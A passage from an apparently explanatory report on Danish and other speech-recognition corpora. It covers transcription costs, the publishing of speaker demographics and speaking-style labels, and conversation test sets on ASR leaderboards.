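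Transcribing the main version of EuroSpeech from scratch would take 400,000 to 500,000 hours at CoRal's rate of eight to ten hours of work per recorded hour. Correcting the existing text would be quicker, but still far too expensive for most projects. Transcribing a hundred hours of informal speech would take 800 to 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. Judging by the Finnish and Danish results, that would be a much better use of a small budget.

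### Publishing who speaks, and how

Publishing details about speakers lets others find skews in the data and choose remedies. CoRal's imbalance is visible only because the project gives each speaker's age, gender, dialect and country of birth. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) likewise gives the ages and genders its Danish volunteers declared, and how many declared them. Publishing such details does not itself make a recogniser more accurate, and there is no evidence that it reduces errors indirectly.

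Labels for speaking style are just as useful and less intrusive. IndicVoices labels every recording as read, spontaneous or conversational. *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection and Out of Domain* (2026) uses these labels to train a detector that distinguishes read from spontaneous speech. A reliable detector could help separate scripted speeches from improvised replies in parliamentary recordings, but it would first need testing on them.

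A labelled conversation corpus can also change how buyers choose recognisers. ryeai (2026) ranked 48 models for Danish in October, and one of its five test sets was CoRal's conversation test. The Open ASR Leaderboard includes a conversation test only for English. Recognisers trained on CoRal will have an advantage on CoRal's test, so a second conversation corpus, recorded in different rooms with different speakers, would make the ranking more trustworthy.
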